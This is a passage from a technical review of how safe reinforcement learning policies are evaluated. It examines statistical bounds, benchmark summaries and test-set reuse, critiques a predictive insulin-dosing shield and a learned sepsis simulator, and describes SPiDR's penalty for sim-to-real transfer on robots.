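| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Counting episodes instead of patients makes the bound on the share of unsafe patients far too low. If each of the nine patients goes through 1,000 days without a violation, putting $n=9{,}000$ in the formula gives a bound of 0.03%. That bound applies to further days for these nine patients, assuming the days are independent. The bound on the share of unsafe patients is still 28%. The formula assumes that each of the nine is really safe, and additional episodes help to check this.

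Testing three policies from different seeds on the same nine patients isn't equivalent to testing on 27 patients either. The formula can be applied to seeds separately. If all ten of ten training runs produce a safe policy, the upper bound on the share of runs that produce an unsafe one is 26%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption of random sampling. Kwon and colleagues used patients 02 to 10 from a fixed set of ten per age group. If we only want to know how a policy does on those ten, no bound is needed, because they tested everyone except the training patient. If we want to know about children with diabetes in general, the nine are not a random sample, and the policy could be unsafe for more than 28% of children even if it was safe for all nine.

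Random sampling is easy in robot simulators. Zubia and colleagues tested 64 combinations of mass and friction on a regular grid. If they had instead drawn 64 at random from the same range and a guide had been safe in all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe combinations would have been 4.6%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 draws, all safe, but no further training, since the policy is frozen.

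### Wins and safe shares

Benchmarks with many tasks need a summary. CRAX has 24 cases, one for each combination of task and level. Its summary gives the share of cases in which each method was safe and the number in which it earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

| Method | Wins | Safe share |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |

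The detailed results suggest that P3O usually earns more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and tends to exceed the cost limit slightly on three navigation tasks. P3O was over the limit in seven cases, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0, while PPO-Lagrangian was over it once, with 25.3. In the 17 cases where both were safe, P3O earned more reward in 14. The totals above give a less fair summary because they make P3O look strong but risky and PPO-Lagrangian look safe but weak.

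The safe share counts CRPO's failure on Point Push, where its cost rounds to 25.0, the same as Sauté RL's failure on Humanoid Velocity, where the cost is 480.5. Scoring the same policies against a limit of 26 instead of 25 would raise CRPO's share from 58% to 79% and P3O's from 71% to 79%. Because such a small change in the limit moves CRPO's safe share by 21 points, the share is a poor measure of how dangerous CRPO is.

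Win counts are also unreliable, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. P3O won the first level of Walker Pathway with 9,137 against 9,095 for Sauté RL, a lead of 0.5% on a task where the typical half-width at ten seeds is about 30%. Five of P3O's eight wins are by 15% or less, so another set of seeds could easily have given several of them to other methods.

### When an average hides a harmed group

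Averages over people can hide a more serious problem than a narrow margin. For example, a clinic with 900 adults, 80 adolescents and 20 children might compare two hypothetical policies.

| Population | Patients | Harmed by policy A | Harmed by policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 0 | 27 |
| Adolescents | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Children | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 30 (3.0%) |

Policy A harms fewer patients and would meet a 5% limit, but it harms every child who uses it. The clinic could use A for adults and adolescents and something else for children, but only if the results are broken down by age.

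A larger random sample doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In a large population with the same proportions, a sample of 59 patients contains no children about 30% of the time. Policy A would then pass with no failures, and the calculated bound would be 5%. That bound is correct for the population as a whole, where A harms 2%, but it doesn't apply to children separately. Claiming a harm rate of at most 5% for each age group requires at least 59 patients from each.

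Weighting the groups equally would reveal A's failure here, because the average would be 33%. With 30 groups, the failure would be harder to see, because one group that is always harmed adds only 3.3 points to the average. A separate result for each group is still needed, whatever the weights.

### Choosing on the test population

All these calculations assume that the test patients were not used to choose the policy. Suppose that a researcher saves 20 versions of a policy during training, each with a true cost of 27 on new patients, and measures each version's cost on the test patients with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the 20 measurements will average about 23.3. A researcher who picks the version with the lowest measurement will usually report that it meets the limit of 25, although the true cost of every version is above that limit.

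The same error arises when researchers tune settings on the test population or report the best of many algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues found that in published Atari results, an algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's score was a maximum over evaluations. When DER was scored the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends choosing settings with one group of seeds and evaluating them with new ones, which removes the bias caused by lucky seeds. In a transfer test, the chosen policy may also fit the test patients, and that advantage would remain in new seeds or episodes with the same patients. Only new patients can remove it, so a transfer benchmark needs a third group of patients for validation, besides those for training and testing. The glucose study with 30 virtual patients mentioned earlier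 kept six for this purpose.

The insulin benchmark has no such group. Kwon and colleagues chose the strength of their shield separately for each algorithm, from three values, based on performance on "a validation split". But the training and test patients together make up each entire age group, so the split must have reused some of them unless the researchers created additional patients. If it included test patients, the results with the shield are somewhat too favorable, though choosing among only three values limits the bias.

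Comparing many algorithms also requires stricter bounds. With eight algorithms, each 95% bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can approach 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by eight. An upper bound of 5% on the unsafe share then requires 99 safe patients instead of 59, and nine safe patients give a bound of 43% instead of 28%. A benchmark that many teams use for years has the same problem on a larger scale. It needs new test patients periodically, or statistical tests that stay valid under repeated checking.

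### A reporting protocol

Testing both algorithms on the same patients makes a comparison much more precise. In this invented example, two policies differ by a few points of Time in Range, while the patients differ by almost 30.

| Patient | Policy A | Policy B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 65 | 3 |
| 2 | 71 | 75 | 4 |
| 3 | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| 4 | 84 | 88 | 4 |
| 5 | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Average | 77 | 80 | 3 |

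Separate 95% intervals for A and B extend more than 13 points on either side of their averages and overlap almost completely. But the interval for the average difference runs from 1.8 to 4.2, so B is better for patients like these. The pairing works best if both policies also face the same meals and sensor errors. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises using separate random generators for the agent and the environment. With a single generator, two networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers at initialization, so the same seed produces different episodes.

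The interval should also account for variation across both seeds and patients. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs at random, with replacement, within each task and recalculates the summary. The tasks stay fixed, so the interval describes other runs on the same tasks. For a claim about new patients, the bootstrap has to resample the patients too. Resampling can't make up for too little data. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the intervals were too narrow with three runs and became reliable at around ten.

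A report on whether safety transfers could follow these steps.

1. Before testing, state the safety measure, the cost limit, the populations and the main comparison.
2. Divide the patients or robots into training, validation and test groups. Choose settings and saved versions of the policy on the validation group, and run the test group once.
3. Train at least ten policies per algorithm and publish the result of every run, including failed ones.
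4. Test all policies on the same subjects in the same episodes, and report the average difference between algorithms as well as their separate scores.
5. For each population, report reward, cost, the number of unsafe subjects and the upper bound on the unsafe share. State how the subjects were sampled.
6. Calculate the interval for each difference by redrawing the training runs of each algorithm and the subjects within each population. Use the same redrawn subjects for both algorithms, repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
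7. List every algorithm and setting tried, and correct the bounds for the number of comparisons.

For a benchmark with three age groups, a 5% bound in each would require 177 test patients per algorithm, or 297 with the correction for eight algorithms. Testing ten policies per age group for one simulated week per patient would then take 1,770 test weeks per algorithm, or 2,970 with the correction. Kwon and colleagues' tests of one algorithm already took 243 such weeks, so the larger test is feasible in simulation if someone creates enough virtual patients.

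## Comparing a policy with the same policy plus a shield

To counter the loss of Time in Range on new patients, Kwon and colleagues propose adding a predictive shield to the trained policy, which stays unchanged. The shield forecasts the effects of the policy's most likely actions and discourages those that look dangerous. With it, PPO-Lagrangian gained 14.15 points of Time in Range on new patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump. But the forecasts may not account for the whole gain, because the shield also has emergency rules and data about each patient that the policy lacks. A paired test on the same patients can show that the shielded policy controls glucose better than the policy alone, but not which part of the shield makes the difference.

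### How the shield changes a decision

At each step, the policy gives a probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ to every action $a$, which combines a bolus level and a meal level. The shield changes these probabilities to

$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}.$$

$M(s,a)$ is zero if the shield accepts the action, and −5, −10 or −15, depending on the algorithm, if the shield penalizes it. The shield's rules depend on current glucose.

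1. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favors a rescue meal, for example 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalizes every insulin dose.
2. Between 60 and 80, it makes no forecasts. Kwon and colleagues argue that small errors in this zone would trigger repeated, unnecessary corrections.
3. From 80 upward, it takes the policy's $k$ likeliest bolus levels, pairs each with every meal level, and forecasts glucose for each pair. It penalizes a pair if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.
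4. Between 70 and 180, it also penalizes all but the two lowest bolus levels, whatever the forecast.

Because the penalties are finite, they make actions less likely without ruling them out. Suppose the policy assigns a 99% probability to a dangerous dose and 1% to no dose. A penalty of −5 divides the dangerous dose's weight by about 148, but the policy still has a 40% chance of choosing it. At −10, the chance drops below 0.5%.

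Taken literally, the third rule can also backfire. When glucose is already above the upper threshold, the forecasts for all the screened actions start too high, so all of them get the same penalty. This leaves their probabilities relative to each other unchanged but shifts probability to the bolus levels outside the top $k$, which the policy rated lowest and the shield never checked. If those levels had a combined probability of 1%, a penalty of −10 on everything else would raise it above 99%. The code may handle this case differently.

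### Fitting the forecaster to a patient

The forecaster, BA-NODE, learns in two stages. Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network that turns a window of recent readings, doses and meals into several candidate curves for the next two hours. Each curve follows from a learned differential equation and represents one way in which glucose might change. The second stage happens at test time. The program takes earlier windows from the same patient, for which it already knows what glucose did next, and finds the weights $w$ that fit them best:

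$$w^*=\arg\min_w\ \|Bw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the candidate curves for the earlier windows, and $y$ holds the glucose changes that followed. The last term keeps the weights small. To make a forecast, the program uses these weights to combine the current candidate curves and adds the result to the latest reading. The network itself doesn't change.

For example, take a single curve and set $\lambda$ to zero. If the curve predicted drops of 20 and 30 mg/dL after two earlier doses, and this patient's glucose actually fell by 30 and 45, the best weight is 1.5. The patient is now at 130, and the curve predicts that a new dose will lower glucose by 40. The weight raises the predicted drop to 60, which would leave the patient at 70 mg/dL, so the shield penalizes the dose. Without the weight, the forecast would have been 90 and the shield would not have penalized the dose.

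In practice, personal weights helped much less than this. Compared with one set of weights per therapy setting, they reduced the average forecast error by 1% to 10%. For children with type 1 diabetes, the error fell only from 31.1 to 30.0 mg/dL. The comparison may understate the benefit, because Kwon and colleagues computed the shared weights from the test patients too.

### The safety theorem and its premise

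Let $\hat g_\tau$ be the forecast for time $\tau$ after an action and $g_\tau$ the true glucose. The theorem assumes that the forecaster rarely overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any time in the forecast period:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_\tau\,(\hat g_\tau-g_\tau)\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the shield raises its lower threshold from 70 to $70+\varepsilon$, any action that passes keeps glucose at or above 70 throughout the period with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof takes two lines:

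- An action that passes has $\hat g_\tau\ge 70+\varepsilon$ at every $\tau$.
- With probability at least $1-\alpha$, we also have $g_\tau\ge\hat g_\tau-\varepsilon$ at every $\tau$, and therefore $g_\tau\ge 70$.

The difficulty is that the premise concerns forecast errors for the patient under treatment. A margin that covers 95% of cases for familiar patients might cover only 70% for someone unusually sensitive to insulin. The theorem would still be true, with $\alpha$ at 30% instead of 5%, but nobody would know $\alpha$ had changed. The shift that makes the policy unsafe can therefore also weaken the guarantee. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the strength of the safety check depends on how well calibrated the forecasts are.

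Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error of 4.42 in their main test. The average absolute error in that test was 2.82, but in their breakdown by age group and therapy it ranges from 8.1 to 30.0 and exceeds the margin in five of the nine groups. They do not explain the discrepancy. If the errors for children with type 1 diabetes follow a bell curve centered on zero, an average absolute error of 30 means that about 40% of forecasts for any given moment are more than 10 mg/dL too high. The share of two-hour forecasts that are that much too high at some point would be larger.

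The premise must also hold in each situation separately. Suppose 5% of all forecasts are too high by more than $\varepsilon$, and in some state all 20 candidate actions would take glucose below 70. On average, up to one of them passes the shield's check by mistake, and if one does, the shield steers the policy toward it.

A robot study by some of the same researchers, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025), uses adaptive conformal prediction instead of a fixed margin. This method widens the margin when recent forecasts have been poor. It needs forecast errors from the new condition, so the program spends the first 100 steps of each episode collecting them. With one step every five minutes, as in the glucose simulator, that would take more than eight hours. The standard guarantee for conformal prediction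 also requires that the order of the errors carry no information, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true when each action affects the next state.

The robot study's safety bound also covers steps at which no action passes the check, while the glucose theorem covers only actions that pass. In the robot study, if forecasts fail with probability $\delta$ and a share $\bar\epsilon$ of steps has no action that passes, the average cost per step is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$. With $\delta=0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.118, almost six times $\delta$.

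The implemented glucose shield lets the policy take other actions too. A penalized dose can still go ahead, and the shield runs no forecast check between 60 and 80. The simulator rejects insulin when the sensor reads below 70, so the missing check matters mainly between 70 and 80. A policy can still give insulin in that range, although the fourth rule makes a large dose unlikely.

### Results in the three therapy settings

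The table shows how adding the shield changed results on new patients. The first number is the change in Time in Range and the second is the change in the coefficient of variation, both in percentage points. A negative change in the coefficient of variation means steadier glucose.

| Algorithm | Type 1 with pump | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70 / −2.56 | +13.54 / −6.68 | +5.17 / −2.83 |
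| CUP | −0.22 / −0.72 | +4.22 / +0.53 | +3.66 / −3.85 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 / −4.26 | +3.48 / −0.40 | +5.44 / −1.53 |
| CRPO | +7.83 / −1.16 | +7.96 / +0.04 | +11.80 / −7.28 |
| PCPO | −0.14 / −3.58 | +2.00 / −0.09 | +2.92 / −0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.05 / −3.21 | +14.15 / −5.50 | +4.46 / +4.39 |
| RCPO | +6.90 / −3.92 | +12.73 / −0.75 | +0.93 / +4.95 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.79 / −0.35 | +4.13 / −0.75 | +0.67 / +5.49 |

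With the shield, Time in Range rose in 22 of the 24 cases, and the Risk Index improved in 23. The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues highlight come from a single therapy setting. Averaged over all three settings, PPO-Lagrangian gained 8.9 points and CPO 7.8. Excluding PCPO, which had failed to train properly, the seven other algorithms gained 6.1 points on average, or almost an hour and a half more in range per day.

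In a second set of full-compliance results, the shield added an average of 4.7 points for the same seven algorithms. Kwon and colleagues chose the penalty by its Time in Range in those same results, which should have made the gains look larger. When patients accepted only half of the recommendations, the shield still added 3.4 points.

Kwon and colleagues interpret the larger gains in type 2 diabetes as a sign that the shield helps more when patients differ more from the training conditions. However, they trained a separate policy for each therapy setting, so type 2 patients do not necessarily differ more from their policy's training conditions than type 1 patients do. The gains could equally be larger because bad doses are easier to correct in the type 2 setting.

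Without a pump, glucose became less steady under three of the algorithms. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue meals cause sudden rises but prevent low glucose, which is worse. The event rates fit this explanation. For PPO-Lagrangian, low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Counting rescue meals would test the explanation directly.

The averages also hide a serious failure. For CPO without a pump, the shielded policies averaged 9.69% low-glucose events across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.59. Because percentages can't be negative, a spread this large means that one policy had about 29% and the other two almost none. The unshielded policies averaged 16.47% with a standard deviation of 4.32, so none of them can have exceeded 21.5%. One shielded policy therefore had more low-glucose events than any unshielded one, although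 the average was lower with the shield.

### A shield made of fixed rules

Kwon and colleagues also tested a rule-based shield that makes no forecasts and is modeled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It forces a rescue meal and blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. If glucose is above 250, it forces a bolus unless at least two units of earlier insulin are still active. The results for PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes are typical.

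| PPO-Lagrangian, type 1 | Time in Range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.49 |
| Rule-based shield | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.35 |
| Predictive shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.90 |

For the seven competent algorithms, the rule-based shield reduced low-glucose events in all 21 combinations of algorithm and therapy. But it increased high-glucose events and worsened the Risk Index in all 21, and it lowered Time in Range in 16. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction causes a low, and the rescue meal then causes another high. The simulator probably makes this worse. It removes the usual one-hour wait between meals when glucose is below 70, so a patient who stays below 70 for 20 minutes could receive several rescue meals before the first has taken effect.

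The rule-based shield beat the predictive one only for PCPO without a pump, with a Time in Range of 47.3% against 45.4%. Kwon and colleagues explain that the predictive shield can only adjust the policy's probabilities, so it can do little with a very bad policy, whereas a fixed rule can override it. This is plausible, but the predictive shield did slightly better with PCPO in the other two therapy settings.

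Forecasting alone may not explain the performance gap between the two shields, because they also differ in when they start a rescue, whether they force corrections and whether they cap boluses in the healthy range. Kwon and colleagues chose the predictive shield's penalty separately for each algorithm but describe no similar tuning of the rule-based thresholds. Better-designed rules might have closed much of the gap.

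### What the bare policy did not have

The bare policy has no memory. The shielded system adds a history of the patient's readings and responses, a model trained on simulated glucose data, a rescue rule and a cap on boluses. The shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions for the seven competent algorithms, so the combined system is in effect a different controller. The comparison therefore tests whether adding these components together helps, but it can't show that checking actions at run time works better than giving the policy the same information.

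The bolus cap could matter a great deal. The competent policies mostly failed on new patients by letting glucose fall too low, and the cap addresses this without any forecast by discouraging large doses when glucose is in the healthy range. The cap appears only in an appendix, and no experiment tests it alone.

The forecaster's training data may also have included the test patients. Kwon and colleagues trained the forecaster on 15 days of simulated glucose data for each age group and evaluated it on another five days. They do not state that they excluded patients 02 to 10 from the first 15 days, and the restriction to patient 01 in Appendix E applies to the policies. In Appendix F, they report an evaluation of the forecaster on all ten patients for each combination of age group and therapy. They call the test set "unseen" there, but this could mean new days from the same patients. The appendices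 don't settle the question, but the split by day makes it more likely than not that the training data included the test patients. If so, the study compared a system that used data from those patients with a policy that used none.

CRPO's gain of 11.80 points is the largest without a pump, but its spread of ±0.00 suggests a single run. Appendix E describes three seeds for all results, and the unshielded CRPO policies had a spread of 0.94 points in Time in Range, so the other shielded runs may have failed or gone missing. The spread would also be zero if the same policy were repeated with the same random numbers. Kwon and colleagues do not explain the zero spread, which also appears for PCPO in their second set of full-compliance results. Excluding CRPO lowers the average gain of the competent algorithms in this setting from 4.6 points across seven algorithms to 3.4 across six.

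### Experiments that would isolate the shield's effect

Further versions of the system, called control arms, would separate these influences. Each should use the same policies and test patients.

| Control arm | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Rescue rule alone, below 60 mg/dL | How much of the gain comes from emergency meals |
| Rescue rule and bolus cap, without forecasts | How much the forecasts add to the fixed rules |
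| Full shield, with a forecaster trained without the test patients | Whether the gain extends to patients who are new to the whole system |
| Full shield, with one set of weights from other patients | How much fitting the forecaster to each patient helps |
| An adaptive policy with the same data and no shield | Whether the policy could use the information as well as the shield does |

If PPO-Lagrangian rose from 79% to 88% with the two fixed rules and to 93% with the full shield, the forecasts would account for only 5 points of the 14-point gain.

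The adaptive policy is the hardest arm to build. Researchers could give it the forecaster's fitted weights as extra inputs, but those weights would vary little if the policy trained only on patient 01, so it could not learn to use them. Researchers would have to train it on the same patients as the forecaster. Another option is SCARED, the safe in-context method of Moeini and colleagues.

The 2025 robot study came closer to a fair comparison. Kwon and colleagues gave the competing algorithms the true values of gravity, mass, friction and other hidden parameters, while their own system had to infer them. They also tested the shield alone, a change to the training objective alone, and both together. They trained with parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values, then tested with more obstacles and with values outside that range, as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5. The combined version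 balanced return and cost well on all the tasks, and each part alone usually did somewhat worse.

However, a policy given the true parameters may not be able to use them. In the study's own tests, the inferred description sometimes worked better than the true values, even though the study treats its informed competitors as an upper limit for any method that infers the parameters. An equal-information arm should therefore give the unshielded policy the inferred description too. The benefit was also less consistent in a side experiment that varied how many actions the shield sampled under the training conditions. The combined version had a lower cost than plain RCPO in only 19 of 32 cases.

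To show that the shield reduces the safety generalization gap, the glucose study also needs results for the shielded policies on patient 01, the training patient. Suppose a policy without the shield scores 85% on the training patient and 75% on new patients, and the shield raises these scores to 95% and 85%. The shield would have improved glucose control for both, but the gap would still be 10 points, so the policy's safety would transfer no better than before.

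## From safety in simulation to safety in the real system

The simulated patients in the glucose benchmark have different constants but share equations, a sensor model and rules for meals. If the equations leave out something that matters in a real body, such as the rise in glucose during an infection, a policy could pass on all nine held-out patients and fail on a real one. Grids of robot masses and frictions have the same weakness. If the simulated motors respond instantly and the real ones don't, all 64 cells contain the same error.

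Let $x^*$ stand for the real system. The change in a policy's cost between training and real use has two parts:

$$J_C(\pi,x^*)-J_C(\pi;P_{\text{train}})=\underbrace{J_C(\pi;P_{\text{test}})-J_C(\pi;P_{\text{train}})}_{\text{gap in simulation}}+\underbrace{J_C(\pi,x^*)-J_C(\pi;P_{\text{test}})}_{\text{simulator error}}.$$

Testing on more simulated patients gives a more precise estimate of safety in simulation, but adds no information about whether that safety carries over to real patients. If a policy is safe for all 59 of 59 randomly drawn virtual patients, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of patients for whom it is unsafe is 5%, but this bound applies only to patients that the simulator can generate.

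Training on a wider range of simulator settings doesn't necessarily help either. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for a small race car in a simulator that ignores the forces between the tires and the ground, then tested it in one that includes them, where the car exceeded its cost limit. Widening the range of throttle settings in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not fix this, presumably because no throttle setting can reproduce the effect of a sliding tire.

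### A simulator learned from patient records

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, learned much of their simulator from hospital records instead of writing down every equation. Their main setting is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays. For each of 770 patients they fitted a separate model,

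$$\frac{ds}{dt}=f_i(s,a)+N_i(s,a).$$

The state $s$ holds six measurements, including blood oxygen, urine output and lactate. The action $a$ sets the patient's oxygen supply, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The function $f_i$ is a simplified set of physiological equations with coefficients for patient $i$, and $N_i$ is a neural network that corrects the errors of $f_i$. Because each patient has a separate network, a held-out patient can differ from the training patients in more than a few constants.

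The policy sets the treatment 20 times in 96 hours, either every 4.8 hours or at intervals it chooses. Its reward is higher when the patient's organ-failure score is lower. The cost counts violations of three criteria, chiefly a lactate level of 4.0 mmol/L or more, a sign of poor circulation.

Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of policy on 70 held-out patients, testing each one on the patient's own model. They trained the population policy on a model of 100 other patients, the cluster policy on a model of ten similar patients, and the individual policy on the test patient's own model. The table gives their results for TRPO-Lagrangian, first with fixed timing and then with timing chosen by the policy.

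| Policy | Final organ-failure score (lower is better) | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 5.63 / 5.87 | 97.5% / 96.0% |
| Cluster | 6.61 / 6.55 | 91.5% / 88.4% |
| Population | 7.34 / 7.28 | 89.2% / 89.4% |

The individual policy serves as a reference policy, which the glucose benchmark lacks. The 8.3-point difference in safe time between the individual and population policies at fixed timing is therefore transfer loss. With chosen timing, the cluster policy had a better organ-failure score than the population policy but slightly less safe time. Wang and colleagues conclude that effectiveness and safety need not improve together. However, each policy was trained only once, so a one-point difference could be due to chance.

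The averages don't show how unevenly the harm was distributed across patients. Under the population policy at fixed timing, safe time averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 29.5 points across patients, which is close to the largest possible for that average. Most patients must therefore have had safe lactate almost all the time, while roughly one in ten almost never had it.

A second setting covers dangerously low blood pressure in ten held-out patients. When the policies chose their own timing, blood pressure stayed above the lower safety threshold 96% of the time with the individual policy, 62% with the cluster policy and 54% with the population policy. A neural network generated these synthetic records from the same hospital database, so they are not an independent check against reality.

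Learning from records reduces the dependence on hand-written equations, but each record shows only what happened under the treatment that the patient received. More records can't show what another treatment would have done for that patient. Doctors also tend to raise vasopressor doses when a patient gets worse, so a model could learn that the drug causes the decline. A model can therefore reproduce every record and still be wrong about the effects of the doses that a new policy would choose. The models are also flexible, with about 50,000 parameters per patient, while the example patient's record covers 130 hours.

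Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe MedGym as a benchmark for comparing algorithms, not a validated prediction of how real patients respond. They also note that the individual and cluster policies depend on a model fitted to the test patient's record, which no doctor has when treatment begins. The study includes no algorithms designed for incomplete observations or for safety in continuous time, which they list as another limit. The organ-failure score omits blood clotting because too many values were missing from the records, so a policy that harmed clotting would lose no reward for it.

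### Why domain randomization can understate the cost

Robot researchers usually respond to an inaccurate simulator with domain randomization, which means training across many randomly drawn simulator settings. With a safety constraint, the policy must satisfy $J_C(\pi;P)\le d$, where $P$ is the distribution of settings and $d$ is the cost limit. This limits the average cost over the settings, but the cost on the real system may be higher. Suppose training uses a floor with good grip and a slippery one equally often, and $d=25$. A fast policy has a cost of 5 on the first floor and 40 on the second. Its average cost is 22.5, so it satisfies the constraint, but its cost will be 40 if the real floor is slippery.

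The real system may also lie outside the simulated range. As and colleagues construct a small example in which every simulator is almost right and the policy still fails. With one choice of numbers, a high-reward action leads to a costly state 55% of the time in every simulator and 60% of the time in reality, while the limit is exactly 55%. Training picks this action because it meets the limit in simulation. Drawing some simulators more often than others would not help, since the figure is 55% in all of them. The example is extreme, but constrained algorithms do tend to finish close to their limit.

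As and colleagues prove a bound on how large the underestimate can be:

$$J_C(\pi,x^*)\le J_C(\pi;P)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_x(s,a)\big].$$

The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a multiple of the simulators' average prediction error. $W_x(s,a)$ is the distance between the next states that simulator $x$ and the real system would produce after action $a$ in state $s$. The inner average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation. $L$ is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

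Small prediction errors can create a large gap between simulated and real cost. At $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99. If moving the robot by one meter changes its future cost by at most 20, then with an average prediction error of one centimeter, the real cost could exceed the simulated cost by up to 99 × 20 × 0.01 = 19.8.

### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

The bound isn't directly usable, because calculating $W_x$ requires knowing how the real system behaves. SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each training step it runs the chosen action from the current state in $n$ additional, randomly drawn simulators. It calculates the variance of each component of the predicted next state, adds these variances to get $v(s,a)$, and trains on the penalized cost

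$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

$\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be. It stays fixed during training, unlike a Lagrange multiplier. SPiDR requires no other changes to the training program, and As and colleagues combined it with several constrained algorithms. In three tasks where they varied $n$, eight additional simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit and added little computing time.

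In the example with two floors, suppose the two simulators' predictions of the fast robot's next position differ by 0.4 m on 50 steps of an episode, so the variance of the predictions on each of those steps is 0.04. A slow policy has a cost of 10 on the floor with good grip and 14 on the slippery one, and the simulators' predictions for it differ by only 0.1 m. The example leaves out discounting.

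| | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over the two floors | 22.5 | 12 |
| Variance on each of the 50 steps | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Total penalty at λ = 10 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Penalized cost (limit 25) | 42.5 (fails) | 13.25 (passes) |

The penalty rules out the fast policy, whose real cost on the slippery floor is 40. At $\lambda=1$, however, the policy would have a penalized cost of 24.5 and would pass.

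The safety theorem says that if the penalty is always at least as large as the true error term, any policy that keeps the penalized cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it. To connect the simulators' disagreement with the true error, As and colleagues assume that the real system is close to the average of the simulators and that the simulators' predictions always vary by some minimum amount. The guarantee depends heavily on these assumptions. For example, if every simulator omits the same motor delay, their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong, which makes the penalty too small. The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the limit on penalized cost, which may not be true if $\lambda$ is high.

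In practice, As and colleagues tune $\lambda$ on the real robot. They start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, run the resulting policy, and lower $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first value is high enough, the first deployment is safe without any real data. The later policies still run zero-shot, but their $\lambda$ is chosen using real measurements.

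### Tests on two robots and six simulated tasks

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with all training in simulation. The car had to reach a target. It incurred a cost for leaving the arena and for hitting an obstacle, with a higher cost for faster collisions. The Go1 had to follow steering commands and incurred a cost whenever a joint went beyond 75% of its limit. Each policy had five trials if run on the car and ten if run on the Go1.

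On both robots, domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met the limit in both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because its slower, more cautious policies didn't overshoot the target, as policies trained with domain randomization often did. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. The safety result on the Go1 held when PPO replaced SAC, the algorithm in the first experiment.

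These are the only tests on physical machines in the studies of constrained policies compared so far, and they directly show domain randomization failing. But they involve only one car and one Go1, so they can't show how often SPiDR would fail across a fleet whose machines differ in wear or battery charge.

A simpler remedy would be to train with a lower cost limit. On the race car, As and colleagues tried limits of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough. At a limit of 0, the algorithm failed to meet the constraint even in training, so that run provides little evidence about whether a strict limit would transfer. A lower limit also adds the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR adds it mainly where the simulators disagree.

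The six simulated tasks allow more controlled comparisons. In each, the test changes something that stayed fixed in training.

| Task | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | Motor strength | Pole length |
| Walker Walk | Motor strength | Torso length |
| Quadruped Run | Strength of some leg motors | Torso density, friction, strength of the other motors |
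| Humanoid Walk | Strength of the hip motors | Friction, strength of the knee motors |
| Point Goal 2 | Motor strength | Mass, damping |
| Race Car | Throttle setting | Equations that include tire forces and motor behavior |

SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks, while domain randomization and training in a single normal simulator failed to meet it on any. As and colleagues also found that, on every task, the penalty was large enough to cover the difference between the cost in training and the cost in the test, though only barely on Humanoid Walk.

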